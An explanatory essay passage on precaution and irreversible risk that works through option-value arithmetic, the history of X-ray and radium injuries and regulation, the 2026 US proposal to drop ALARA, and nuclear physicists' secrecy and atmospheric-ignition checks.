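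In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed how to count the value of waiting for evidence. An irreversible decision destroys the chance to choose later with better information, a loss that is easy to overlook. Keeping that chance open has a value, called *option value*, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

Suppose using a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful. People can deploy it now or wait one period. If they will know by then whether it is harmful, they will deploy it only if it is safe. Waiting therefore brings nothing in the first period and a 90 per cent chance of 10 in the second, or 9 on average.

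If people can stop the harm once losses reach 30, they should deploy now. They gain 10 in the first period. In the second, they have a 90 per cent chance of gaining another 10, worth 9, and a 10 per cent chance of losing 30, which subtracts 3. The expected total is 16.

If the harm is irreversible and would mean a loss of 150, they should wait. Deploying now brings a benefit of 20 over the two periods, because stopping after the first would not undo the damage. But a 10 per cent chance of losing 150 is an expected loss of 15, which leaves an expected net gain of only 5.

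Deploying now becomes the better choice if the harm is irreversible but waiting teaches people nothing. If they waited, they would face the same expected loss of 15 in the second period for a benefit of only 10, so they would do better not to deploy at all. Waiting is therefore worth 0, while deploying now is still worth 5.

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| People can stop the harm after it costs 30 | 10 + 9 − 3 = 16 | 9 |
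| The harm is irreversible and costs 150 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 9 |
| The harm is irreversible and waiting teaches nothing | 20 − 15 = 5 | 0 |

In the second situation, a simple comparison of benefits and expected harm would favour deploying now, because the expected net gain is 5. It would favour deployment whenever the possible harm was below 200. Once people account for what they could learn by waiting, they should wait if the possible harm exceeds 110.

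### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement about precaution comes down to four questions, and changing the numbers in the example shows why each matters.

Whether waiting is better depends partly on whether people can foresee the harm without using the technology. If waiting might not reveal the truth about the irreversible harm, it is better only when the chance that it will is more than about 56 per cent. Wildavsky would usually have put that chance low, because he thought people discovered most faults through use. Parson's account suggests that it is high for familiar pollutants and low for new kinds of harm.

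In the example, the choice depends on how much damage the technology has done by the time people stop using it. Even if they can stop, deploying now is a mistake if that damage would exceed 100, as it might with a disease that takes decades to appear. The loss from an existential catastrophe would be so large that people might do best never to deploy, even if waiting taught them nothing.

Waiting is less attractive to a country if others may deploy anyway and everyone would suffer the irreversible harm. If the others go ahead, the country that waited loses the first period's benefit and still runs the risk, which leaves it with 10 − 15 = −5. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that others deploy is below about 29 per cent. Parson thinks research is the easiest activity to restrain, but he is much less hopeful about gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could already buy for about $200 when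 he was writing.

Whether waiting is better depends partly on how much benefit delay gives up. If the technology brought a benefit of 14 per period instead of 10, deploying now would be slightly better than waiting, even with the irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026) gives the benefits lost to delay much more weight in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people now alive count. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not necessarily endorse this way of counting, all things considered.

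In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The AI Futures Project, a research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The dispute is partly about whose losses count. If future generations count too, as they did in Bostrom's 2002 paper, extinction becomes a far greater loss and a long delay is easier to justify.

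## How early the harm from X-rays and radium was known

X-rays are a good test of whether people can foresee a technology's harms before using it, because their use spread within weeks and doctors wrote about the injuries from the first year on. Nobody foresaw the burns, but users reported them within three months. The first reports of cancer came after six or seven years, and radiation experts took half a century to accept that small doses might cause it too.

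### Burns, shields and the first deaths

Röntgen sent out his prints on 1 January 1896. John Daniel, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, probably wrote the first report of an injury, which he signed on 23 March. That same year, Thomas Edison and others noted injuries to skin and eyes, and Edison warned against too much exposure, according to Lambert's chapter *Radiation* in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection.

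The physicist Elihu Thomson tested the danger on himself. He repeatedly held his left little finger in the path of the X-rays over several days and severely injured it. He then urged other users to be careful, "or there may be cause for regret when too late". His other fingers made a good comparison, so the test was strong evidence that something coming from the tube caused burns, but it didn't show whether the X-rays were responsible.

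William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had also studied medicine, turned such warnings into practical advice. By Lambert's count he published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904. He told doctors to shield the tube, narrow the beam and use the smallest exposure that would do. He also devised a test for the shielding, which passed if a photographic plate outside it did not fog within seven minutes. His animal experiments suggested that X-rays could injure a foetus, and he warned about the risks of X-raying pregnant women.

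Edison's caution came too late for his assistant, Clarence Dally, who lost an arm to radiation burns and died in 1904. *The Rise of Radiation Protection* (Serwer, 1976), a history of the years before the Second World War, dates doctors' first reports of sterility, blood changes and cancer to 1902 and 1903. Researchers reported leukaemia and a sometimes fatal anaemia shortly before the First World War, but most of the profession did not recognise these effects until about 1920.

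A doctor who bought an X-ray machine in 1896 could not have known that it might cause cancer, but one who bought a machine in 1904 could have known this and read how to shield it.

### From the first injuries to binding law

Radiologists in Germany published the first formal protection rules in 1913, and British radiologists followed in 1915. In 1928 an international congress set up the body that is now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Its first recommendations contained no dose limit. *Radiation protection biology then and now* (2019) quotes their advice that an operator with rested eyes, standing at his usual post in the dark, should see no appreciable glow from a fluorescent screen.

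| Step | Year | Years after the first reported injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations on protection begin to appear in radiology journals | about 1902 | 6 |
| First formal rules, in Germany | 1913 | 17 |
| First international recommendations | 1928 | 32 |
| First international dose limit | 1934 | 38 |
| First binding regulations in the United Kingdom | 1961 | 65 |
| Separate British regulations for medical use | 1988 | 92 |

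These figures somewhat overstate how long people went without protection. Voluntary advice and better equipment both reduced injuries. Exposures of more than an hour were common with early tubes, until William Coolidge invented a much better tube in 1913.

But voluntary advice did not reach everyone who owned a machine. In the 1940s and 1950s nearly every shoe shop had an X-ray device that showed children their feet inside new shoes. Beauty shops removed unwanted hair with X-rays. Doctors used them to remove the hair of children with ringworm, and many of those children later developed cancer. No specific law prevented these uses, even though the first reports of burns had appeared forty or fifty years earlier.

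### Why the warnings failed

Early users could not measure a dose properly, which made warnings against too much exposure hard to follow. Radiologists had no agreed unit of exposure until they adopted the roentgen in 1928. Before that, hospital staff often calibrated a machine by timing how long it took to redden the skin of someone's thigh, and called the result an "erythema dose".

Many doctors blamed the burns on static electricity around the tube or on patients' unusual sensitivity. Some explanations suited people with equipment to promote. In December 1896 G. A. Frei, who had developed a static-electricity machine for producing X-rays, claimed that X-rays from this type of machine were harmless, and Thomson had developed a competing device. In 1897 the editor of an American X-ray journal wrote that he saw no good reason to believe that X-rays had ever injured human tissue. Experiments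 by Robert Kienböck in Vienna indicated in 1900 that the rays themselves caused the burns, but some doctors went on blaming electricity for several years.

Cancer, the worst harm, was the easiest to ignore because it appeared years after exposure. Burns appeared within days or weeks, so a radiologist who avoided them could believe that his methods were safe, even if he had already received enough radiation to cause cancer. In the 1920s, two decades after the first reports of radiation cancer, people who proposed dose limits were still trying mainly to prevent immediate injuries. By 1934 two British writers had collected reports of more than 200 radiologists whose deaths from cancer and similar diseases they attributed to radiation.

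Doctors were reluctant to listen to the warnings because the medical benefits were real. X-rays let them see broken bones inside a living patient. The injuries also suggested a treatment, since rays that destroyed healthy tissue might destroy tumours. A Chicago woman with breast cancer was the first to receive it, in 1896.

None of this fully explains why radiologists were so slow to protect themselves. Serwer found that the profession did little to promote protection unless it thought that courts, newspapers or insurance companies threatened medical radiology, even though radiologists were suffering much of the harm. When the British radiologist Ironside Bruce died in March 1921, newspapers asked whether X-ray tubes had enough shielding, and the Röntgen Society responded by disparaging the press's grasp of science. Even so, radiologists in several countries set up protection committees in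 the early 1920s.

Lawsuits and newspaper stories usually follow injuries, so the effect of public pressure is hard to separate from the effect of growing evidence. Still, Serwer's finding is a problem for supporters of fast deployment, who expect people to correct harms as they appear, because radiologists saw the harm on their own hands and many still needed outside pressure before they acted.

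### The radium dial painters

Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898. Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, both burned their skin by carrying radioactive samples in their pockets. So people knew early on that radium could injure the body from outside, but they knew much less about what it did inside the body.

Around 1913 an American company began to make a cheap luminous paint containing radium, which manufacturers put on watches and aircraft instruments. Sharpe reports in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters* that painters completed 8,500 dials in 1913 and 2.2 million in 1919. About a thousand people worked in the New Jersey industry between 1917 and 1924, most of them in the town of Orange. The painters were mostly young women, and the company paid them by the dial. They shaped their fine brushes to a point with their lips.

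Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at an insurance company, later calculated that a woman who painted 250 dials a day and licked her brush fourteen times for each would swallow about 1.75 grams of paint daily. ORAU's *Radium Girls*, an account by an organisation that runs a museum of radioactivity, reports that some plants taught the women to lick their brushes. Instructors sometimes swallowed paint to show that it was harmless. Yet most luminising plants outside New Jersey applied their paint with glass rods or metal pen nibs, so a cheap and safer method already existed.

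The first known victim died in September 1922. The next month, a doctor in Orange reported that another painter's jawbone was dying and blamed phosphorus. State and local inspectors looked for phosphorus at the plants, found none and recorded no violation. But Martin Szamatolski, a chemist at the state health department, wrote in January 1923 that he believed radium was responsible. He was right, though he had little evidence, and he repeated this in April after samples of the paint had been analysed.

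Seven painters died between 1922 and 1924. Nobody investigated, and the death certificates named causes such as syphilis, anaemia and phosphorus poisoning. Doctors performed no autopsies, partly because the health department had mistakenly passed the plants as safe, so nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

Later accounts sometimes confuse radium jaw with "phossy jaw," an older industrial disease that phosphorus caused, especially among match workers. Lambert treats the two names as synonyms and writes that the dentist Theodor Blum blamed phosphorus in 1924. According to Sharpe, Blum was unsure of the cause and used the words "radium jaw" in a footnote. It was the doctor in Orange who had mistakenly diagnosed phosphorus poisoning, two years earlier.

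Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, provided the proof. In June 1925 he performed an autopsy on a chemist who had worked at the plant for fourteen years, and tests detected 14 micrograms of radioactive material in the body. That October he defined radium poisoning as a new occupational disease, based on two autopsies and five living workers whose breath was radioactive. By June 1931 he had attributed eighteen deaths to radium.

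Workers kept dying long after the Orange plant closed in 1926. The table gives the causes of death Sharpe lists for New Jersey radium workers.

| Period | Anaemia | Bone death and infection | Bone cancer | Other cancers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1922–1930 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1931–1940 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1941–1950 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 1951–1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| 1961–1966 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

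Many of the other cancers were probably unrelated to radium, because the women were reaching an age when cancer is common. Bone cancer is rare at any age, so radium probably caused most of those eighteen deaths. Researchers who studied nearly 3,000 dial painters from New Jersey and elsewhere found 55 bone cancers.

### What the company knew, and what the courts could do

Sharpe concludes that neither the company nor its workers nor their doctors knew how dangerous radium was. Sabin von Sochocky, who probably invented the paint and owned part of the company, died of radium-induced anaemia in 1928, which suggests that he too had underestimated the danger.

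This defence is much weaker for the years after January 1923, when Szamatolski put his suspicion in writing. The company may not have heard of it, but by April 1924 managers were worried enough to bring in three experts from Harvard, though apparently to ask about zinc rather than radium. The experts advised the women to stop putting brushes in their mouths, and concluded that it was reasonable to assume a link between radioactive material and the injuries. Pending lawsuits delayed their report until August 1925. In Illinois, the Radium Dial Company also denied liability when Catherine Donohue and other painters took legal action. Donohue died in July 1938, aged 35, three months before the final ruling in her favour.

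In New Jersey, five women sued in May 1927 for a total of $1.25 million. The company replied that they had missed the state's two-year deadline for such claims. A judge acting as a private citizen helped arrange a settlement in June 1928 that gave each woman $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and future medical care. In a later case, a court ruled that the two years began when a painter licked her brushes, even if she had not known that radium was dangerous.

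The painter whose illness the Orange doctor reported in 1922 had left her job in good health two and a half years earlier, so under that rule she would already have lost her right to sue. New Jersey added radium poisoning to its compensation law in 1926, but only for workers who became disabled within five months of their last exposure. The disease took longer to appear than the law allowed for a claim, so general law, which Dickinson and Thierer would rely on, failed many of the painters.

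Sharpe thinks doctors might take longer to notice such a disease today. Orange was a small place where many of the women walked to work, and their doctors knew one another and the medical examiner, Martland. Most American counties then had no examiner as capable as him.

### Radithor and the limit drawn from the victims

On 30 May 1925 the *New York Times* reported a "New Radium Disease". Radithor, a tonic with radium as its active ingredient, went on sale the same year. Its sellers claimed it cured complaints from stomach ulcers to impotence, and people bought about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist and well-known golfer, drank about 1,000 bottles and died in 1932.

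Radithor is a clearer case of a missed warning than the early X-ray burns. A national newspaper had already reported evidence that swallowed radium could kill, and the tonic had no medical value. But that evidence concerned factory workers, and nobody was responsible for applying it to a product people drank at home. According to *Radiation protection biology then and now*, publicity about Byers and the dial painters changed public opinion about radiation more than any careful biological experiment did.

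In 1936 the US Food and Drug Administration asked scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how much radium was acceptable in products such as toothpaste and skin cream. They began by testing rats, but soon found that rats could tolerate several hundred times as much radium as people. A strong precautionary rule that accepted rat tests as proof of safety might therefore have allowed a lethal product.

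The researchers turned instead to 27 people who had taken in radium at work or as medicine. Those with less than 0.5 microcuries in their bodies seemed unharmed, while injuries occurred among people with more than 1.2. (A microcurie is roughly the radioactivity of one microgram of radium.) The National Bureau of Standards then recommended that people stop working with radium once their bodies contained 0.1 microcuries, a fifth of the level that had seemed harmless.

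When scientists exhumed the first known dial-painter victim in 1927, they found 48.4 micrograms of radium, about 480 times this limit. (Sharpe's figure of about five thousand times appears to be a slip.) The limit was useful and guided work with radioactive materials for many years. But it was based on only 27 cases, and the people involved had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Weighing the lives that X-rays saved

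Early X-rays almost certainly saved far more people than the number of radiologists they killed, though it is difficult to say how many. If they had saved one patient a year in each of 1,000 hospitals, they would have saved 250 people in three months, more than the 200 or so radiologist deaths that had been compiled by 1934. This comparison leaves out injured patients, whom nobody counted properly, but there would have to be very many of them to reverse the result.

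Banning X-rays until someone proved them safe would therefore have been a serious mistake. A short delay would not have helped much either. A trial of two or three years in a few hospitals would have revealed the burns but ended before any cancers appeared.

The benefits do not excuse the lack of shielding. Doctors could have enclosed the tube, narrowed the beam and kept their hands out of it, and still seen the broken bone. By 1904 Rollins had described most of what they needed to do. The best policy would probably have been to use X-rays for medicine at once, require shielding as soon as people knew how to provide it, and keep the machines out of shoe shops. Radium paint was less valuable, though luminous instruments helped pilots in wartime. A rule against licking brushes would have preserved that benefit with few drawbacks.

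### From a tolerance dose to no safe dose

Until the Second World War, experts assumed that there was a *tolerance dose*, an amount of radiation that caused no harm. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a limit of one-hundredth of an erythema dose a month, very roughly 700 millisieverts a year. The millisievert is a modern unit of dose that takes account of biological effect. The ICRP now recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average. Mutscheller and others who suggested limits in the 1920s relied on judgement, without any studies of long-term health.

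Research in genetics undermined the idea of a tolerance dose. In 1927 Hermann Muller, who was trying to learn what genes were rather than to protect radiologists, showed that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies. In 1935 three scientists in Germany found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe level. The ICRP's predecessor had adopted a tolerance dose in 1934 and did not act on the new finding.

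In 1949, experts meeting in Canada concluded that any exposure might carry some risk and that people should keep it "as low as practicable". In 1956, during the dispute over fallout from nuclear weapons tests, scientific committees in the United States and Britain both reported that genetic damage rose in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Regulators later applied the same assumption to cancer, relying mostly on the health records of atomic bomb survivors in Japan.

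This assumption is the *linear no-threshold model*:

excess risk = coefficient × dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to estimate the effect of small releases from nuclear plants. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC calculates that 25 millirem a year for 70 years would cause 0.09 extra fatal cancers per 100 people. The total dose is 1,750 millirem, or 0.0175 sieverts, so the estimate implies a fatal cancer risk of about 5 per cent per sievert (0.09 per cent ÷ 0.0175).

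The table applies that coefficient to several doses. The results for workers are based on receiving the full limit every year, which very few workers do.

| Exposure | Total dose in sieverts | Extra risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| One chest X-ray (10 millirem) | 0.0001 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 millirem a year for 70 years | 0.007 | about 1 in 2,900 |
| 25 millirem a year for 70 years | 0.0175 | about 1 in 1,100 |
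| One year at Mutscheller's tolerance dose | 0.7 | 3.5 per cent |
| 40 years at the ICRP's limit for workers | 0.8 | 4 per cent |
| 40 years at the US limit for workers | 2 | 10 per cent |

If the model is right, a single year at the dose Mutscheller thought harmless carried a risk of about 1 in 29.

The model is very hard to check at low doses. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, and 2,000 of them would die of cancer anyway. The model predicts five extra deaths, but chance alone could easily change the total by forty. Some scientists think radiation does no harm below some threshold, or even that small doses are beneficial. Two very large studies of radiation workers have so far supported a roughly linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses.

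In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays during pregnancy with childhood leukaemia, which was early evidence that small doses matter. Doctors at first did not believe her, although Rollins had warned against such X-rays more than fifty years earlier for a different reason. By one later estimate, these X-rays caused about 5 per cent of childhood cancers, or about 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

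Regulators' use of the linear no-threshold model is a form of precaution, because they limit small doses of radiation without proof that such doses cause harm. If a threshold exists, much of the effort to reduce doses below it prevents no harm. Critics of nuclear regulation blame the model for some of the cost of nuclear power.

### The American proposal of 2026

If no dose is completely safe, a dose limit alone is not enough protection. American regulators have therefore also required plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle they introduced in 1971. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

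On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to remove ALARA but keep its existing dose limits for workers and the public. It also kept the linear no-threshold model. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency acknowledged the model has limitations but found no alternative that was ready for use and had enough scientific support.

A worker's annual limit would remain 5 rem (50 millisieverts), although employers could allow up to twice that in one year if the five-year average stayed below the limit. Below the limit, protective measures would depend on the expected dose. For example, workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem would also need individual monitoring. Plants would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses already below the limit wherever that was reasonable.

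The NRC argues that inspectors and companies have come to treat "as low as reasonably achievable" as "as low as possible", which costs money without making anyone noticeably safer. Excessive precautions can also cause harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the example of a worker in a respirator and full protective clothing, who may be in more danger from heat than from a low dose of radiation. *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the industry expects to keep doses well below the limits anyway, because working in areas with higher radiation is slow and expensive.

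The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, objects that the NRC accepts the science but rejects the policy that follows from it. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), UCS warns that companies may spend less on shielding. Edwin Lyman, who directs UCS's nuclear safety work, says that ALARA already allows companies to consider costs, and that the NRC should improve it. He also criticises a plan to loosen the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Higley, who likes parts of the proposal, is concerned that the American limit for workers would remain two and a half times the ICRP's recommended average. That gap has mattered little so far because ALARA has helped to keep doses far below the limit.

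The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the industry and less than $1 million for federal and state regulators. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist who thinks people have misinterpreted ALARA, told Nuclear News that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose even slightly, which could cancel the savings. The NRC may gain more from making new reactors quicker to design and license, but that benefit is harder to estimate.

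The NRC's strongest point is that "reasonable" needs a definition. Its proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. If the risk of death is 5 per cent per sievert, one person-rem causes 0.0005 expected deaths, so this comes to about $10 million for each death prevented. Requiring companies to make every dose reduction that costs less than this would have given them a clear stopping point while keeping the purpose of ALARA. Instead, the NRC would generally let companies use such calculations to justify making no further reductions, without requiring them to make the reductions that pass the test.

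The public could comment on the proposed rule until 31 August. On 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. An earlier NRC schedule had listed 23 November 2026.

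## How nuclear physicists handled secrecy and the risk of igniting the atmosphere

Unlike early X-ray users, who learned about the danger from their own injuries, some nuclear physicists foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone could build one. They also feared that Nazi Germany would build it first, so their case is a good test of whether people who foresee a danger hold back when they have a rival. They mostly did not. They kept some results secret and checked whether a bomb might set the air on fire, but they still built one.

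### Szilárd's secret patent

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. The reaction starts when a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows with every round. A reactor keeps the number of splits per round steady, while a bomb lets it grow until the uranium blows apart.

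Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He applied for a patent in 1934. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after Szilárd warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

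Historians disagree about what Szilárd's patent was for. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes it as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. Alex Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, argues that Szilárd mainly wanted the British authorities to fund his research, and that they had good reason not to. Szilárd knew of no nuclear process that would sustain a chain reaction, and the ones he proposed would not have worked.

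In 1935 Szilárd suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Collingridge described much the same problem 45 years later.

### The appeal to Joliot

News of fission reached New York, where Szilárd was now living, in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd by assuming it was real and preparing for it.

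On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was probably studying the same question. The letter made little impression, because it said only that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilárd had meanwhile found the same thing. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Before the two men heard of the French paper, they met the physicist Edward Teller to decide whether to publish. Szilárd and Teller opposed publishing, and Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, approves of this vote because, when each scientist decides alone, the one most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone.

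After the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

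Joliot refused about a week later, for several reasons that Weart describes. He believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He was right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have used tonnes of natural uranium. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. He worried that if rivals published first, his team might struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. And he mistakenly thought an American group had already given the secret away, when it had found only some delayed neutrons that could not sustain a chain reaction.

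On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and by 29 April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

It is hard to say how much delay Joliot's silence would have caused. Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a uranium chain reaction within about a week of one another, so the idea itself could not have stayed secret for long. But only the groups in Paris and New York were then running experiments of this kind. If both had kept quiet, other countries might have taken some months longer to learn that a chain reaction was a real prospect.

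### Journal controls and the graphite measurements

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing fission research when war began in September 1939. The United States was still neutral, and when Szilárd pressed a government committee about secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilárd had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publication, since they still had reputations to make.

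In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, without realising that it was a step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Scientists, including some in Britain, protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee reviewed the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks Breit controlled what American journals printed about fission, without any government order.

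The table, based on Weart and Ord, compares four results with what German physicists learned.

| Result | What its discoverers did | What happened in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission | Joliot's team published it in April 1939 | Physicists alerted the government at once |
| Graphite absorbs very few neutrons | Fermi withheld it in 1940 | Physicists measured it wrongly and never found their mistake |
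| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Louis Turner, at Princeton, withheld it in May 1940 | Physicists worked it out in July 1940 |
| Neptunium | The Berkeley physicists published it in June 1940 | Physicists apparently missed the paper, but isolated neptunium themselves by May 1941 |

The secret most likely to have mattered concerned graphite. Most reactors of the kind physicists were planning need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite would do this while absorbing hardly any neutrons. When Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilárd's side. Later that year German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure. They turned to heavy water, which was scarce,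 and never got enough of it.

Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading American journal in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. This is good evidence against Weart, but it is not conclusive, because Fermi had won a Nobel Prize in 1938 and German physicists might have paid more attention to a paper by him.

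Secrecy also had drawbacks. The British had made the same mistake about graphite and did not learn of it until the Americans told them. Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent scientists disappeared from the journals.

In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Grace reached a mixed verdict on Szilárd's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report*, she found that he made several important and correct predictions. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, since the project was far behind the American one for other reasons. The table supports her caution, since the Germans worked out the use of plutonium only two months after Turner withheld it.

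Wellerstein thinks Szilárd's campaign had its largest effect on American institutions. The campaign got physicists used to having their papers reviewed for security, and the government later built its own system on that habit. Most of those involved expected the secrecy to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

### Why Szilárd also wanted the bomb

Szilárd wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, not from everyone. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany might build atomic bombs and urging the United States to work on them. Grace and Wellerstein both think the letter had less influence than people usually suppose. The letter led to a small committee that financed experiments. The push for a full bomb project came in 1941 from British scientists, who had concluded that a bomb was more practical than the Americans thought.

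Szilárd changed his position on using the atomic bomb once Germany was no longer a rival. In a letter of January 1944, quoted in Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, he argued that governments were unlikely to agree to control uranium unless someone had used atomic bombs in the war. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, he organised a petition by 70 scientists against dropping the bomb on Japan, but President Truman's government went ahead and used it.

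Germany stopped trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, but the Americans knew very little about this. In 1943 some of their leading scientists were so worried that Germany might poison food supplies with radioactive material that they began planning such a weapon themselves. Ord thinks some scientists would have stopped work on the bomb if they had known how little progress the Germans were making. But he points out that better information before 1942 would probably have made the Americans hurry, and that racing was reasonable given what they knew.

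### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could set off nuclear reactions in the surrounding air. Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, described the episode to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely".

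The feared process would have gone as follows:

1. The explosion makes two nitrogen nuclei collide so hard that they react, which releases energy.
2. The products of the reaction share that energy with the nuclei around them, which may then react in turn.
3. They also pass energy to electrons, which lose it as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.
4. The reaction spreads only if step 1 releases energy faster than step 3 removes it.

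Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the comparison in August 1946, a year after the first test. Wellerstein writes on his blog Restricted Data that it is not clear whether physicists had used exactly this reasoning before the test. Where the three men were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that radiation would always carry away more energy than the reactions released.

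The margin of safety narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but heating enough air to such a temperature would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, a further kind of radiation loss would have stopped the reaction. The report still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument by comparing the bomb with the stars. The air around a bomb reached about one million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million. Even there, the main reactions take millions of years. A star's reactions continue because its heat escapes very slowly, but a small volume of hot air or water cools almost at once. Bethe considered existing bombs "safe by enormous margins", but added that physicists must do a new calculation before testing any improved design.

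Later calculations supported him. At the Livermore weapons laboratory, Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. In 1979 two other Livermore scientists calculated that igniting the sea would require a bomb of about 20 million megatons and water with twenty times its actual content of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

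There was no real danger of igniting the atmosphere, and checking for it took very little effort. The concern does not count as a false alarm, since the physicists never stopped work over it.

### Compton's limit of three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her account. Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan's article gives the limit as one in three million, which is a misprint or a slip.)

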